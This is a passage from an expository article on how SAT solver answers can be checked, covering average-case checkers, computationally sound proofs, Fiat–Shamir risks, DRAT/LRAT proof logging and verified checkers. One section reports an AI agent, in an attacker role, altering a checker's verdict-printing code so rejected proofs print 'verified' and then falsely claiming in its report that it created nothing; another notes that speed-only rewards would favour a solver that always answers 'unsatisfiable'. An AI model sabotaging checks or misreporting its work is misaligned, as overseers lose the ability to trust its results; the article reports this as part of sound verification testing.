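3. If the solver passes, the checker runs the conversion on the user's instance with this solver and outputs the result.

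A solver that is wrong too often on D′ almost certainly fails the test. If the solver is not wrong too often, the conversion's guarantee applies, and the result is either right or "I do not know", except with small probability. Mahmoody and Xiao's checker has the same design but replaces the conversion with a reduction from SAT to inverting a one-way function.

Hirahara and Santhanam suggest that an average-case checker may be feasible, even though all attempts to build a full checker for SAT have failed. The known barriers to an average-case checker are also weaker. Bogdanov and Trevisan's theorem concerns methods that solve every instance, whereas a conversion may abstain on some. Hirahara and Santhanam note that the theorem's implications for conversions are unexplored.

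A still weaker kind of checker exists for every NP-complete problem. Its soundness holds only on average, meaning that for each solver, the probability of a wrong output on a random instance from D is at most δ. The checker tests the solver on random instances and, if the solver passes, repeats whatever it outputs. In the example, such a checker with δ = 5 per cent could accept the solver and pass on all 20 wrong "no" answers, because it certifies only the solver's average error rate. Soundness for each formula remains an open problem.

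Hirahara and Santhanam prove that errorless and error-prone heuristics are equally powerful for problems where every instance has exactly one certificate, whether the answer is "yes" or "no". One such problem is deciding whether a number has a small divisor, since every number has only one prime factorisation. Very roughly, a user can ask the heuristic for the certificate, test it, and treat a failed test as "I do not know", which turns errors into abstentions. For SAT, this method would leave every "no" unconfirmed, because there are no known certificates for "no".

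### A world where the conversion fails

Hirahara and Nanashima (2022), in *Finding Errorless Pessiland in Error-Prone Heuristica*, give a reason to expect that a conversion for NP will be hard to find. They construct an imaginary oracle that answers certain questions in a single step and let every algorithm use it. With this oracle, every NP problem has an efficient error-prone heuristic for every distribution that an efficient program can sample. But some NP problem, paired with one of these distributions, has no errorless heuristic even with circuits of size 2^o(n/log n), which is far above any polynomial.

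Conversions may still be possible in our world, which has no such oracle, but the result rules out one way of proving it. Many arguments in complexity theory treat programs as black boxes and would remain valid if every program could use the same oracle. No such argument can prove that error-prone heuristics for NP always lead to errorless ones, since that conclusion is false in Hirahara and Nanashima's world.

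The same limit applies to building checkers, because Hirahara and Santhanam's step from a checker to a conversion remains valid when every program can use an oracle. Proving that NP-complete problems have non-adaptive average-case checkers, at least without advice, would therefore also need a different type of argument. The sumcheck protocol relies on such an argument, because it turns the formula itself into a polynomial.

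### One-way functions limit how many "no" answers anyone can confirm

One-way functions help a user make test formulas, but they also limit what an efficient checker can confirm. For example, test formulas made from a pseudorandom generator's outputs are satisfiable, while those made from random strings are almost certainly not.

Suppose an efficient solver and checker confirm a wrong "no" with probability at most one in a million. Then they confirm "no" for at most about one in a million of the formulas made from the generator's outputs, since "no" is wrong for all of these. If they confirmed "no" noticeably more often for formulas made from random strings, they could efficiently tell random strings from the generator's outputs, which is impossible. So they confirm almost none of the correct "no" answers on formulas made from random strings. This is a standard argument applied to checkers.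 The limit holds however good the solver is on other formulas, but it doesn't limit how many correct "no" answers they can confirm on, for example, formulas from circuit design.

A checker might do better if it could occasionally confirm a wrong "no". *On optimal heuristic randomized semidecision procedures* (Hirsch, Itsykson and colleagues, 2010) studies such procedures, called *heuristic acceptors*. A heuristic acceptor for unsatisfiable formulas works with a distribution of satisfiable formulas and a number d. It must accept every unsatisfiable formula and may wrongly accept some satisfiable ones, but the satisfiable formulas it accepts with probability 1/8 or more must make up less than 1/d of the distribution. If it doesn't accept a formula, it keeps running and never outputs "rejected". It counts as efficient if its typical running time on unsatisfiable formulas is polynomial in d and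 the formula's length.

An efficient heuristic acceptor confirms every correct "no" and rarely confirms a wrong one. Hirsch and colleagues prove that some problem in coNP, with some distribution that an efficient program can sample, has no efficient heuristic acceptor if and only if *infinitely-often one-way functions* exist. These functions must be hard to invert at infinitely many input lengths, but not necessarily at every large one.

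The proof that one-way functions rule out acceptors uses a pseudorandom generator that stretches n bits to n + 1 bits. The instances are strings of n + 1 bits, and the right answer is "no" if no seed produces the string. At least half of these strings have no seed. An efficient acceptor accepts each of those within its typical running time with probability at least 1/2, so it accepts a random string with probability at least 1/4. With a suitable d, it accepts the generator's outputs with probability below 1/10, so it distinguishes them from random strings and breaks the generator.

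For the other direction, suppose that an efficient program generates instances whose right answer is "yes", and that the user can efficiently invert it, meaning recover coin flips that make it output a given instance. To judge a "no" on an instance x, the user tries to invert the program on x. If the user finds coin flips that produce x, the right answer is "yes" and the user rejects the "no". Otherwise the user accepts it. A correct "no" always passes, because no coin flips produce x. A wrong "no" passes only when the inversion fails, which is rare for instances that the program generates. So if no efficient acceptor exists for this distribution, the program is hard to invert and yields a one-way function.

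If one-way functions did not exist, there would therefore be efficient procedures that confirm every correct "no" and rarely confirm a wrong one on any given distribution. But these procedures would be sound only on average, and they could confirm a wrong "no" every time on an unusual formula. Soundness on every formula, which an errorless heuristic provides, might still be impossible.

### If errorless heuristics existed for every distribution

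Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2021 that if every problem in the polynomial hierarchy has, for every distribution that an efficient program can sample, an efficient errorless heuristic that rarely abstains, then a randomised algorithm can solve every instance of every problem in the hierarchy in time 2^O(n/log n). This is faster than a search through 2^n possibilities once n is large, but too slow to count as efficient. Nobody knows whether the same assumption implies polynomial time.

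*The Gap Between Average-Case and Worst-Case Complexity* (Goldberg, Hu and colleagues, 2026) shows exactly what a proof of this would require. It considers the length of the shortest program that outputs a given string within t steps, where the program may use random bits and an oracle for a problem in the hierarchy. The task is to distinguish strings that have a short program from strings that have none, even when programs for the latter are allowed to be slightly longer and take more time. In the standard version of this task, the time limit can grow from t to a fixed power of t. In the mild version, it can grow only to t plus a polynomial in the string's length.

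Goldberg and colleagues prove that the standard task is easy exactly when every problem in the hierarchy has efficient errorless heuristics, and the mild task is easy exactly when every such problem has an efficient randomised algorithm. The open question about the hierarchy is therefore equivalent to whether an efficient algorithm for the standard task would lead to one for the mild task. They also construct an oracle with which the standard task is easy and the mild task is hard, so black-box arguments can't settle this question either.

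Their most relevant result for someone checking a solver is that they can remove the extra time altogether for algorithms that only have to work on most strings. An errorless heuristic for the standard task leads to an errorless one for the version with no extra time, and a separate result shows that an error-prone heuristic leads to another error-prone one. Neither result turns an error-prone heuristic into an errorless one, so a user whose solver makes unmarked mistakes would still need a conversion like Hirahara and Santhanam's, or a certificate for each "no".

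## Can cryptography give a short proof of a "no"?

Cryptography can make a "no" easy to check if the user accepts a weaker kind of proof. Unlike an ordinary proof system, a *computationally sound* proof system may allow proofs of false statements, as long as no efficient program can find one. Micali (2000) developed this idea in *Computationally Sound Proofs* and applied it to heuristics for NP-complete problems.

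The sumcheck protocol is sound even against a prover with unlimited computing power, which is more protection than the user of a heuristic needs. A heuristic is efficient by definition, so it can't find a false proof that takes an enormous computation to find. Requiring soundness only against provers with limited computing power also makes more statements provable. With a polynomial-time verifier, interactive proofs cover exactly the problems in PSPACE, while Micali shows that computationally sound proofs can cover all of EXP, which most researchers believe is larger.

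A statement in Micali's system has four parts: a program M, an input x, an output y and a number of steps t. It is true if M, run on x, outputs y after exactly t steps. The user chooses a security parameter k, large enough for the length of the statement, and the system has to meet two conditions:

- *Feasible completeness*: if the statement is true, the prover finds a proof in time polynomial in t, k and the statement's length. The proof's length and the time to check it are polynomial in k and the statement's length alone.
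- *Computational soundness*: if the statement is false, a prover that can take at most 2^(ck) steps finds an accepted proof with probability at most 2^(−dk), where c and d are positive constants.

The statement contains t as a binary number, so a computation of 10^18 steps adds only 60 digits to it. The checking time can therefore grow with the logarithm of t rather than with t.

### From a long computation to a short proof

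Micali's construction extends one that Joe Kilian published in 1992. It has five steps:

1. *Record the computation.* The prover runs M on x and writes down the full history, meaning the state of the machine after every step. Checking this history directly would take the user about as long as running M.
2. *Encode the history.* The prover turns the history into a longer string, called a *probabilistically checkable proof*. The encoding spreads any error over much of the string, so a randomised test can detect it by reading only a few positions. If the statement is true, the test always accepts the correct string. If the statement is false, the test rejects every string with probability at least 1/2.
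3. *Commit to the string.* The prover cuts the string into blocks, hashes neighbouring blocks in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and so on until one hash remains. This structure is a *hash tree*, and the prover sends the user only the last hash, called the root.
4. *Open a few positions.* The user picks the test's random positions. The prover returns the blocks at those positions, along with the hashes that the user needs to recompute the root from each block. The user accepts if every recomputed root matches and the test accepts.
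5. *Remove the dialogue.* Instead of waiting for the user's questions, the prover applies another hash function to the statement and the root, and uses the result to pick the positions. The proof is then a single message that anyone can check.

The commitment prevents the prover from making up the string after seeing the questions. Without it, as Micali points out, a dishonest prover could succeed every time by inventing answers that fit the few positions queried. Sending the whole string would also prevent this, but the user would have to receive and read all of it.

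Suppose the string has eight blocks, numbered 0 to 7, and the user asks for block 3. The prover returns blocks 2 and 3, the hash of blocks 0 and 1, and the hash that covers blocks 4 to 7. The user hashes blocks 2 and 3 together, hashes the result with the hash of blocks 0 and 1, and then hashes that with the hash for blocks 4 to 7. The final value has to equal the root. The prover would need two different inputs with the same hash somewhere along this path to pass off a different block 3.

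Doubling the length of the string adds only one hash to each opening. Suppose the string has 2^60 bits, which is over 100 petabytes, and that blocks and hashes have 256 bits each. The tree then has 2^52 blocks, and an opening consists of one block and 52 hashes, or about 1.7 kilobytes. If the test opens 1,000 positions, the proof takes up about 1.7 megabytes. For a string 1,000 times as long, the same number of openings would add only about 0.3 megabytes. (The figure of 1,000 is invented. The real number of positions grows with k and with a power of the logarithm of the computation's length.)

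### What the construction assumes

The encoding relies on a proven theorem, but the hash tree requires the unproven assumption that collision-resistant hash functions exist. *A Modular Approach to Succinct Arguments for QMA* (2026) notes that, for problems in NP, any such function is enough for Kilian's method. As far as anyone knows, this assumption is stronger than the existence of one-way functions, because nobody has found a way to build collision-resistant functions from arbitrary one-way functions. The version with a dialogue needs no other assumption and takes four messages: the user picks the hash function, the prover sends the root, the user sends the positions, and the prover opens them.

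Using a hash to choose the positions is harder to justify. Micali analysed this step in the *random oracle model*, which replaces the hash function with a truly random function that everyone can query. In this model, a cheating prover can only try one root after another until it gets positions at which its false string passes. If each root works with probability 2^-k, this takes about 2^k attempts.

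The user therefore needs a larger number of repetitions, k, than in a dialogue. If the user asks the questions, a cheating prover gets only one attempt, and with 20 repetitions of the test it succeeds with probability below one in a million. If a hash picks the questions, the prover can privately try a million roots and send only one that works. With k = 128, the prover would need to try about 2^128 roots, which would take about ten trillion years at 10^18 per second.

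But a real hash function isn't random, since anyone can read its code. Replacing the questions with a hash is called the *Fiat–Shamir transformation*, and cryptographers have known since the 1990s that some constructions are secure with a random oracle but insecure with every real function. *On the (In)security of Kilian-Based SNARGs* (Bartusek, Bronfman and colleagues, 2019) showed that this problem can affect the Kilian–Micali construction. It gave a collision-resistant function that, when used in the tree, makes the construction unsound for a very large class of encodings, whatever function picks the questions. It also gave an interactive kind of encoding that makes the construction unsound with every choice of hash functions.

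Both examples are contrived, and neither breaks the construction with ordinary components. But they show that a proof of its soundness must rely on special properties of those components. Guan and Yogev (2025), in *Micali's SNARG, Function Vector Commitments, and Fiat–Shamir*, proved soundness without a random oracle for particular components, although one of these is a special type of commitment that they can build only from strong assumptions.

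In 2025, cryptographers found attacks on protocols that look somewhat less artificial. Schneier on Security's *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol* calls the result exciting in theory, but it describes the situations as still "highly contrived" and expects no practical attacks. Programming mistakes, however, have already caused problems in practice. Ciobotaru, Peter and Velichkov, in *The Last Challenge Attack on Fiat-Shamir in KZG-based SNARKs*, describe a real verifier that was vulnerable to attack because it computed its last question incorrectly.

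A user who can question the prover directly avoids these risks by choosing the positions with coin flips. The hash is useful when a proof has to convince other people later or be a single message for another reason.

### Proving what the solver printed

Suppose a solver H prints "no" for a formula F after a billion steps. A short, computationally sound proof can confirm this, and Micali estimates that producing the proof takes time proportional to H's running time. But the proof doesn't show that F is unsatisfiable, because a program that always prints "no" would have an equally valid proof of its output for every formula.

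Micali calls this kind of proof *certified computation*. It confirms that an output is what a given program should produce on a given input, whatever the program is meant to do. This rules out errors from faulty hardware or operating systems. It would also let a customer pay a company to run a long computation and then check that the company ran it, and for how many steps. The same verifier works for all programs, so proving it correct is worth the effort. But if the heuristic H has design mistakes, a certified run reproduces them exactly.

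To prove that F is unsatisfiable, the prover can certify a run of a program known to be correct. Exhaustive search is the simplest choice, and Micali points out that such programs are often short enough for people to be confident in their design. But the prover has to finish the search, even if the heuristic printed its "no" within a second. A formula with 50 variables has 2^50 assignments, or about 10^15, and testing them all at a billion per second takes 13 days. If each test takes 1,000 steps and the run's history uses just one bit per step, the history fills over 100 petabytes before the prover encodes it. With 100 variables, the search alone would take about 40 trillion years.

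The user's work stays small in all these cases because it depends only on the logarithm of the number of steps. Any other provably correct SAT algorithm could replace exhaustive search, and the prover's work would then depend on how long that algorithm takes on F.

The prover can avoid the search if it already has a *refutation*, a proof that F is unsatisfiable, such as a resolution proof. It then proves that it has a string that a simple refutation checker accepts, without sending the string. Such a computationally sound proof is called a *succinct argument* for NP. According to *The Hunting of the SNARK*, the time to check such an argument is polynomial in k, in the length of the statement and in log t, where t is the time needed to check the string directly. For a refutation that takes a billion steps to check, log t is only about 30. If F is satisfiable, no refutation exists, so the prover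 would have to find a proof of a false statement.

This method shortens what the user reads, but someone still has to find the refutation, and a heuristic that prints only "no" doesn't provide one.

### Micali's checkers for solvers that err

Micali also used computationally sound proofs to define a new kind of checker. He objected that Blum's definition lets a checker reject every efficient SAT solver without examining its answer on the user's formula. For example, a hypothetical Blum checker for SAT could first require the solver to invert a one-way function.

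He concluded that a checker should ask only about formulas that are roughly as hard as the user's own. His *computationally sound checkers* work with *one-sided heuristics*, which print either a satisfying assignment or "no". Given a formula F, the checker creates a second formula, here called G, with three properties:

- At least one of F and G is satisfiable.
- If F is satisfiable, no efficient algorithm can find a solution to G, except with negligible probability.
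- If F is unsatisfiable, G is not much harder than F.

To create G, the user chooses a SAT algorithm D that is always right but may be slow, and a random string r. The checker then uses Cook's translation to turn the statement "there is a short proof, valid for r, that D printed 'no' for F" into the formula G. If F is unsatisfiable, D prints "no", so such a proof exists and G is satisfiable. If F is satisfiable, D never prints "no", so any such proof is false, and no efficient program can find one.

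The third property holds because, when F is unsatisfiable, an algorithm can solve G by reading F, D and r off the formula, running D on F, and turning the history of that run into a proof. This takes time polynomial in D's running time on F, so G is easy for this algorithm whenever F is easy for D.

The user submits F to the heuristic and, if the answer is "no", submits G as well. There are three possible results:

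- The heuristic solves F. The user tests the assignment and knows that F is satisfiable.
- The heuristic solves G. The solution contains a computationally sound proof that F is unsatisfiable, which an efficient heuristic could almost never have found if F were satisfiable.
- The heuristic prints "no" for both. At least one of these answers is wrong, so the heuristic has made a mistake.

| | Blum's checker | Micali's checker |
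|---|---|---|
| Sound against | every program | efficient programs |
| Must confirm a right "no" if | the solver is right on all instances | the solver is right on F and G |
| Questions to the solver | any instances, possibly much harder ones | F and at most one other formula |
| Meaning of a rejection | the solver is wrong somewhere | the solver is wrong on F or G |

Micali's checker can therefore confirm answers from a solver that is wrong on many other formulas. The restriction to one-sided heuristics also avoids relying on the solver's answers to other formulas. With a solver that prints only "yes" or "no", the user would have to find the solution by self-reduction, and Micali points out that fixing some of an easy formula's variables can produce very hard formulas.

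But the checker doesn't guarantee much coverage. G describes a program that checks cryptographic proofs, and there is no particular reason to expect a heuristic that does well on timetables to solve such a formula. The direct way to solve G requires knowing how the checker built it. An efficient heuristic can't use this method if D needs 2^50 steps on F, and if D needs only a few seconds, the user could run D instead. So on formulas where the user needs the heuristic, it would probably print "no" for G, and the user would learn only that the heuristic is wrong on F or G.

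Micali described his ideas as preliminary and left a related problem open. He asked for a checker that takes a description of a set of formulas and queries the heuristic only on the user's formula and members of that set. If the heuristic is right on the whole set and the user's formula belongs to it, the checker should confirm the answer.

### Have the necessary proofs been built?

Micali's *Computationally-sound checkers* (1998) states that the checkers need a special type of computationally sound proof. The checker has to write the verifier as a formula, and a random oracle can't be written as one because it has no code. The proof also has to be a single message, since G can't describe a dialogue. Micali therefore assumed that there are one-message proofs that are valid for a random string chosen in advance. In 2000 he could only conjecture that they exist.

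They now seem to exist if a problem called *learning with errors* is hard. The problem is to recover a secret list of numbers from many linear equations, each with a small random error, and many cryptographic systems rely on its difficulty. Chen, Rothblum and Tell (2024) report in *Fiat-Shamir in the Plain Model from Derandomization* that a 2021 construction by Choudhuri and colleagues gives every problem in EXP a two-message argument with a polynomial-time verifier, under standard cryptographic assumptions. This covers the statement that D printed "no" for F, because that computation has at most exponential length. The user's message can replace the random string. To match Micali's definition, the assumptions would have to hold even against attackers with much more than polynomial time. This is an inference from the definitions, not a published result about his checkers.

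Chen, Rothblum and Tell prove a result that needs no shared string. Under a new hardness assumption, every problem in PSPACE, including unsatisfiability, has certificates that a deterministic program can check in polynomial time. Producing a certificate takes a fixed exponential amount of time, and any program whose running time is polynomial in that amount has only a negligible chance of finding a false one. The assumption is that some function is easy to compute, but no efficient algorithm can find inputs on which a program with much less memory computes it correctly.

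Their guarantee covers only a single program that works for all input lengths. If a false certificate exists for some length, someone could write it into a program for that length. If the user picks a shared random string after the program is finished, a false certificate stored in the program is unlikely to be valid for that string.

Another construction suits exhaustive search particularly well. *SNARGs for Bounded Depth Computations and PPAD Hardness from Sub-Exponential LWE*, by Jawale, Kalai and colleagues, covers computations written as circuits, whose depth is the number of layers that must be evaluated in sequence. Apart from logarithmic factors in the circuit's size, the checking time is proportional to the depth plus the length of the input. For a formula with 50 variables and 400 three-part clauses, a circuit can test all 2^50 assignments in parallel and then combine the results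 in pairs, using only about 60 layers. By the paper's bounds, the user's check would be fast, but the prover would still have to evaluate the whole circuit.

Researchers have also made progress on the storage problem. *Unambiguous SNARGs for P from LWE with Applications to PPAD Hardness* (Chen, Freitag and colleagues, 2025) constructs *incrementally verifiable computation* for polynomial-time programs, assuming only that no polynomial-time algorithm solves learning with errors. The prover keeps a short proof up to date while the program runs, so it doesn't have to store the whole history. The proofs are also *unambiguous*, meaning it is infeasible to find two different accepted proofs of the same statement.

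These constructions deal with deterministic computations, which is all that Micali's checkers need. Proving in a single message that a refutation exists is harder, because the user never sees the refutation. Craig Gentry and Daniel Wichs showed in 2011 that a security proof for such arguments can't rest on standard assumptions if it treats the attacker as a black box. Two recent constructions rely on assumptions of an unusual kind:

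- Devadas, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *SNARGs for NP and Non-Signaling PCPs, Revisited*, assume that learning with errors is hard and add a purely mathematical conjecture about polynomials over the real numbers. Their security proof avoids the barrier because it doesn't treat the attacker as a black box.
- Hsieh, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *SNARGs for NP from Unprovability of Mathematical Theorems*, assume that a weak theory of arithmetic can't prove the correctness of any method for certifying that tautologies are hard for Extended Frege, a strong proof system for logical formulas. Hsieh and colleagues also need learning with errors and two further assumptions.

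Devadas and colleagues, like Guan and Yogev, prove soundness only for statements that are fixed before anyone chooses the shared string. A user checking one answer can meet this condition by choosing the formula before generating the string.

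## How are the answers of real SAT solvers checked today?

Practical SAT solvers work around the lack of a program checker by supporting a "no" answer with a proof. The solver records each new clause it derives during its search, a practice called *proof logging*, and a small independent program verifies that each one follows from the clauses before it. This program never runs the solver on other formulas, so it can confirm a correct answer even if the solver is wrong on many of them.

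SAT solvers need checking. Fleury (2024) recounts in *SAT solvers* that in 2010 researchers found bugs in nearly all the solvers they ran on randomly generated inputs. He and his colleagues also examined a published comparison of old and new solvers, and found formulas that some solvers had called satisfiable and others unsatisfiable. The SAT Competition, where developers compare their solvers every year, eventually made proofs of unsatisfiability mandatory.

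### A refutation of the five-clause formula

Most modern solvers use *conflict-driven clause learning*. The solver guesses the value of a variable and works out the consequences by *unit propagation*, which means that if all parts of a clause but one are false, the remaining part must be true. When a guess violates a clause, the solver learns a new clause that rules out the guess.

The unsatisfiable formula from the first section has these clauses:

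1. (x1 or x2)
2. (not x1 or x3)
3. (not x2 or not x3)
4. (not x1 or x2)
5. (x1 or not x2)

Suppose the solver guesses that x1 is false. Clause 1 makes x2 true, which violates clause 5, so the solver learns that x1 is true. The rest follows without guessing:

| Line | New clause | Clauses used | Why it follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | x1 | 1, 5 | if x1 is false, clause 1 makes x2 true, which violates clause 5 |
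| 7 | x3 | 6, 2 | if x3 is false, clause 6 makes x1 true, which violates clause 2 |
| 8 | x2 | 6, 4 | if x2 is false, clause 6 makes x1 true, which violates clause 4 |
| 9 | the empty clause | 7, 8, 3 | lines 7 and 8 make x3 and x2 true, which violates clause 3 |

The empty clause can't be true, so the formula has no solution. For every line, the checker assumes the new clause is false, propagates, and accepts the line if this violates some clause. This test is called *reverse unit propagation*, or RUP. One line can stand for several resolution steps, so a real solver would probably leave out lines 7 and 8 and derive the empty clause directly from clauses 6, 2, 4 and 3.

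If the formula didn't contain clause 5, setting only x2 to true would satisfy it. A faulty solver might still print the same proof, but the checker would reject line 6 because assuming that x1 is false makes x2 true and x3 false, which violates none of the four remaining clauses.

### DRAT, LRAT and what the hints save

A proof in the DRAT format lists only the clauses the solver adds and deletes. Solvers learn thousands of clauses per second and soon discard most of them, so listing the deletions lets the checker free memory too. For line 6, a DRAT checker gets only the clause "x1" and has to search for the clauses that lead to a violation, here clauses 1 and 5. This search is fast with five clauses but slow with millions.

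LRAT numbers the clauses and adds the third column of the table, which lists the clauses to use, in order. With these *hints*, the checker doesn't have to search for the clauses. It reads the proof once and checks each line using only the clauses named there. If a hint is wrong, the line fails the test, so wrong hints can't make the checker accept an invalid proof.

A program such as drat-trim can work out the hints afterwards from a DRAT proof, or the solver can record them as it learns each clause, since it has just used the clauses they refer to. Fleury and his colleagues added this recording to CaDiCaL, a leading solver, and Fleury reports that it caused no loss of performance.

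Both formats also allow *RAT* steps, which add clauses that don't follow from the formula but can't make a satisfiable formula unsatisfiable. For example, a proof can introduce a new variable y that means "x1 and x2" by adding three clauses:

- (not y or x1)
- (not y or x2)
- (y or not x1 or not x2)

The original formula contains no y, so none of these clauses follows from it. But any solution to the formula also satisfies all three once y gets the right value.

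To check a RAT step, the checker picks one part of the new clause, such as y in the third clause. It combines the new clause with each earlier clause that contains the opposite, "not y", leaving out y and "not y". Each combined clause has to pass the RUP test. Here, each one contains both x1 and "not x1", or both x2 and "not x2", so it is always true.

### How long checking takes

Fleury notes that checking a DRAT proof sometimes takes longer than finding it. *Scaling Zero Knowledge UNSAT Verification via Normalized Chaining* (Karthikeyan, Kharitonov and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements with CaDiCaL showing that checking with hints can be faster than solving.

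Parallel solvers are harder to check because they run many searches at once and exchange learned clauses. An earlier method combines the logs from all the searches into one proof, which a single checker then reads from start to finish. *Trusted Scalable SAT Solving With On-The-Fly LRAT Checking* (Schreiber, 2024) instead gives each search its own checker, which tests every clause as soon as the solver derives it.

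Before a clause is shared, the checker signs it with a secret key that only the trusted programs have. The receiving checker recomputes the signature and, if it matches, uses the clause without repeating the check. If a bug or hardware fault corrupts the clause on the way, the signature will still match with a probability of only 2^-128.

Schreiber tested both methods on the 400 formulas of the 2023 SAT Competition. With immediate checking, the median formula took about 40 per cent longer than without checks, on both 76 and 2,432 cores. Producing and checking a combined proof raised the total time to more than 4.3 times the time without checks on 76 cores, and more than 8.5 times on 1,216 cores.

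Because immediate checking takes extra time, the solver still proved fewer formulas unsatisfiable with it (156) than without it (165) on 2,432 cores with a limit of 300 seconds. Immediate checking also leaves no proof that someone else could check later. In slides on the same project, Schreiber mentions that combined proofs sometimes take up hundreds of gigabytes.

### What the user still has to trust

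A checked proof removes the need to trust the solver, but the user still has to trust the program that reads the formula, the checker, and the translation of the original question into a formula. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (Philipp, 2026) reports errors in existing tools at all three points.

The parser in the widely used checker drat-trim reads numbers with a leading zero as octal, so it reads −010 as −8. One test formula required x8 to be true and x10 to be false, with the second requirement written as −010. The formula is satisfiable, but drat-trim read it as requiring x8 to be both true and false, and accepted a one-line proof that it was unsatisfiable.

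The proof checker lrat-check accepts an empty clause with no hints, so it can accept a false proof that a satisfiable formula is unsatisfiable. The latest release of another checker, lrat-trim, had a different error with the same effect.

A solver can give a wrong answer with a valid proof if it encodes the question incorrectly. The solver Sundance handles numbers as well as logical variables, and its input can contain temporary assumptions. Philipp's test assumed x = 1, withdrew that assumption, and then assumed x = 2. Sundance ignored the withdrawal and printed a valid proof that x can't be both 1 and 2. A formally verified checker accepted the proof, although the correct answer to the actual question was "satisfiable".

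If the translation of a timetabling problem into a formula accidentally forbids a room that is free, the formula may be unsatisfiable even though a timetable exists. The proof of unsatisfiability would be correct, but it wouldn't show that the original problem has no solution.

Checkers are much smaller than solvers. Schreiber counts about 1,000 lines of code in his trusted programs, compared with 40,000 in CaDiCaL, 60,000 in the system that coordinates the parallel searches, and over 300,000 in the communication software. Small programs are easier to verify formally, and several LRAT checkers have machine-checked proofs that they accept only unsatisfiable formulas.

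One can also verify a whole solver, as Fleury did with IsaSAT, which needs no proof log. But IsaSAT supports fewer techniques than the best unverified solvers, and Fleury says that full verification is time-consuming and produces slower solvers. A verified solver also doesn't prevent mistakes in the encoding.

### Verified checkers written by AI agents

In November 2026, Philipp reported that AI agents had built formally verified checkers for several kinds of solver. The agents, mostly copies of Claude Opus 5.5, wrote all the code and proofs. A human reviewed the specifications, which define what the checkers must guarantee, but nobody reviewed the rest.

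For LRAT, the agents first wrote a checker and proved it sound in Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof. They then wrote a faster checker in the programming language Rust and used the tool Verus to prove that if this checker accepts, the input file contains a well-formed, unsatisfiable formula. The proof covers reading the file, so the user no longer has to trust an unverified parser.

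Verus itself relies on a solver, z3, to confirm that programs meet their specifications. The agents therefore modified z3 to print proofs. Their checkers confirmed all 3,726 answers that Verus had needed to verify the three Rust checkers and 17 example programs.

The fast LRAT checker accepted all 206 proofs in a test collection, some as large as 4.6 gigabytes. On the larger proofs it was about as fast as lrat-trim, the fastest unverified checker, and with eight threads it needed only 38 per cent of lrat-trim's time. (These timings come from a laptop that was also doing other work.)

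*Mutation testing*, which makes small deliberate changes to a program to test whether the verification tool detects them, exposed a serious gap in the verification of the LRAT checker. One change swapped the commands for reporting acceptance and rejection. The changed checker printed "verified" for every proof it rejected, yet Verus still confirmed that it met its specification, because the soundness proof covered the decision to accept or reject but not the code that reported the decision.

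The agents then changed the checkers so that the command for reporting acceptance can appear only where Verus can prove that the formula is unsatisfiable. After this, Verus rejected all 23 test versions with this type of fault.

The few lines that print the verdict still had no proof. In a later test, an agent playing the attacker changed them so that a setting outside the program could make it print "verified" for a rejected proof. Verus accepted the changed program, and the agent claimed in its final report that it had created nothing. A separate tool now blocks any change to the files that contain these lines.

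A checker that rejects every proof would also be sound, so only tests with valid proofs show that the checker is useful. Philipp also notes that almost all the agents used the same AI model, so an agent that reviews a specification may make the same mistakes as the agent that wrote it.

### Solvers rewritten by language models

Proof logging also makes it possible to use a solver whose code nobody fully understands. Sun, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering heuristics in a complex SAT solver with large language models*, had a language model rewrite parts of a solver to suit particular kinds of formula. The model could change seven functions that control the search, for example which variable it tries next, when it restarts, and which learned clauses it discards. The system kept the changes that made the solver faster.

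On 11 collections of formulas, the rewritten solvers scored on average over 40 per cent better than the original and over 30 per cent better than the leading solvers Kissat and CaDiCaL. The score is the average running time, counting each unsolved formula as twice the time limit.

The rewritten solver improved most on 20 formulas about register allocation, the task of assigning a program's variables to a processor's storage locations. It solved 18 of them within 5,000 seconds, while the original solved about six and Kissat four. On another collection of 80 formulas, Kissat with specially tuned settings solved 76 and the rewritten solver solved 66.

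In principle, functions like these affect only how long the solver takes, because each learned clause follows from the formula whatever the solver guessed. But a programming mistake in a new function could damage a clause in memory and make the solver wrongly report "unsatisfiable". And if a search for better code rewarded speed alone, it would favour a program that immediately prints "unsatisfiable" for every formula.

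Checking each answer prevents both problems. The user substitutes the assignment into the formula after a "yes" and runs a proof checker after a "no", so nobody has to review the new code. A bad change can make the solver slower or cause the checker to reject its proofs, but it can't get a wrong answer accepted.

### Certifying a refutation without reading it

The owner of a refutation may want to keep it secret because it could expose details of a product's design or a commercial solver's methods. A *zero-knowledge* proof convinces the user that the refutation exists while revealing almost nothing else about it.

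A system called ZKUNSAT encodes each clause as a polynomial. The prover commits to these polynomials without revealing them, and the user then checks that the hidden clauses fit together as resolution steps. The main obstacle is memory, because a single line of a solver's proof may combine 40 resolution steps, and ZKUNSAT has to store a commitment for each of the 39 intermediate clauses.

Karthikeyan and colleagues reduced this by handling a fixed number of resolution steps at a time. With 16 steps at a time, the line above needs only two intermediate clauses. The prover pads shorter lines with steps that change nothing, so the user can't tell how long those lines were.

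They tested the method on refutations of 510 formulas from the 2002 SAT Competition, with a limit of 32 gigabytes for each process and 25,000 seconds for each formula:

| Resolution steps at a time | Certified | Out of memory | Out of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (original ZKUNSAT) | 220 | 290 | 0 |
| 3 | 276 | 234 | 0 |
| 5 | 317 | 193 | 0 |
| 16 | 357 | 146 | 7 |
| 32 | 339 | 121 | 50 |

More steps at a time save memory, but the padding takes time, so 16 worked best here. The prover has to choose this number without looking at the proof, since a choice tailored to the proof would reveal something about it.

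The two-prover protocol by Czerner and colleagues is meant to save the user work, not to hide the refutation. They tested it on 2,890 unsatisfiable formulas, and all but 16 finished within the limit of 60 minutes per formula. On the larger formulas, the user's check was about 1,000 times faster than a conventional one, and the messages were about 1,000 times smaller than the proof. But these formulas were small by the standards of the SAT Competition.

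The prototype also leaves out the part of the protocol that tests whether the provers' answers come from data in the right format. The user therefore has to trust that the data describes something in the form of a resolution proof, but doesn't have to trust that the proof is correct. Like the hash-based proofs in the previous section, both systems still need someone to find a refutation first.

### Formulas without short resolution proofs

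The best-known formulas without short resolution proofs encode the claim that n + 1 pigeons fit into n holes with no two in the same hole. For 11 pigeons and 10 holes, the formula has 110 variables, one for each pair of a pigeon and a hole, and 561 clauses. These formulas are obviously unsatisfiable, but Armin Haken proved in 1985 that the length of their shortest resolution proofs grows exponentially with the number of holes.

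This also limits solvers, because clause learning derives each new clause by resolution. A solver that uses only this method needs exponential time on the pigeonhole formulas, however good its heuristics are.

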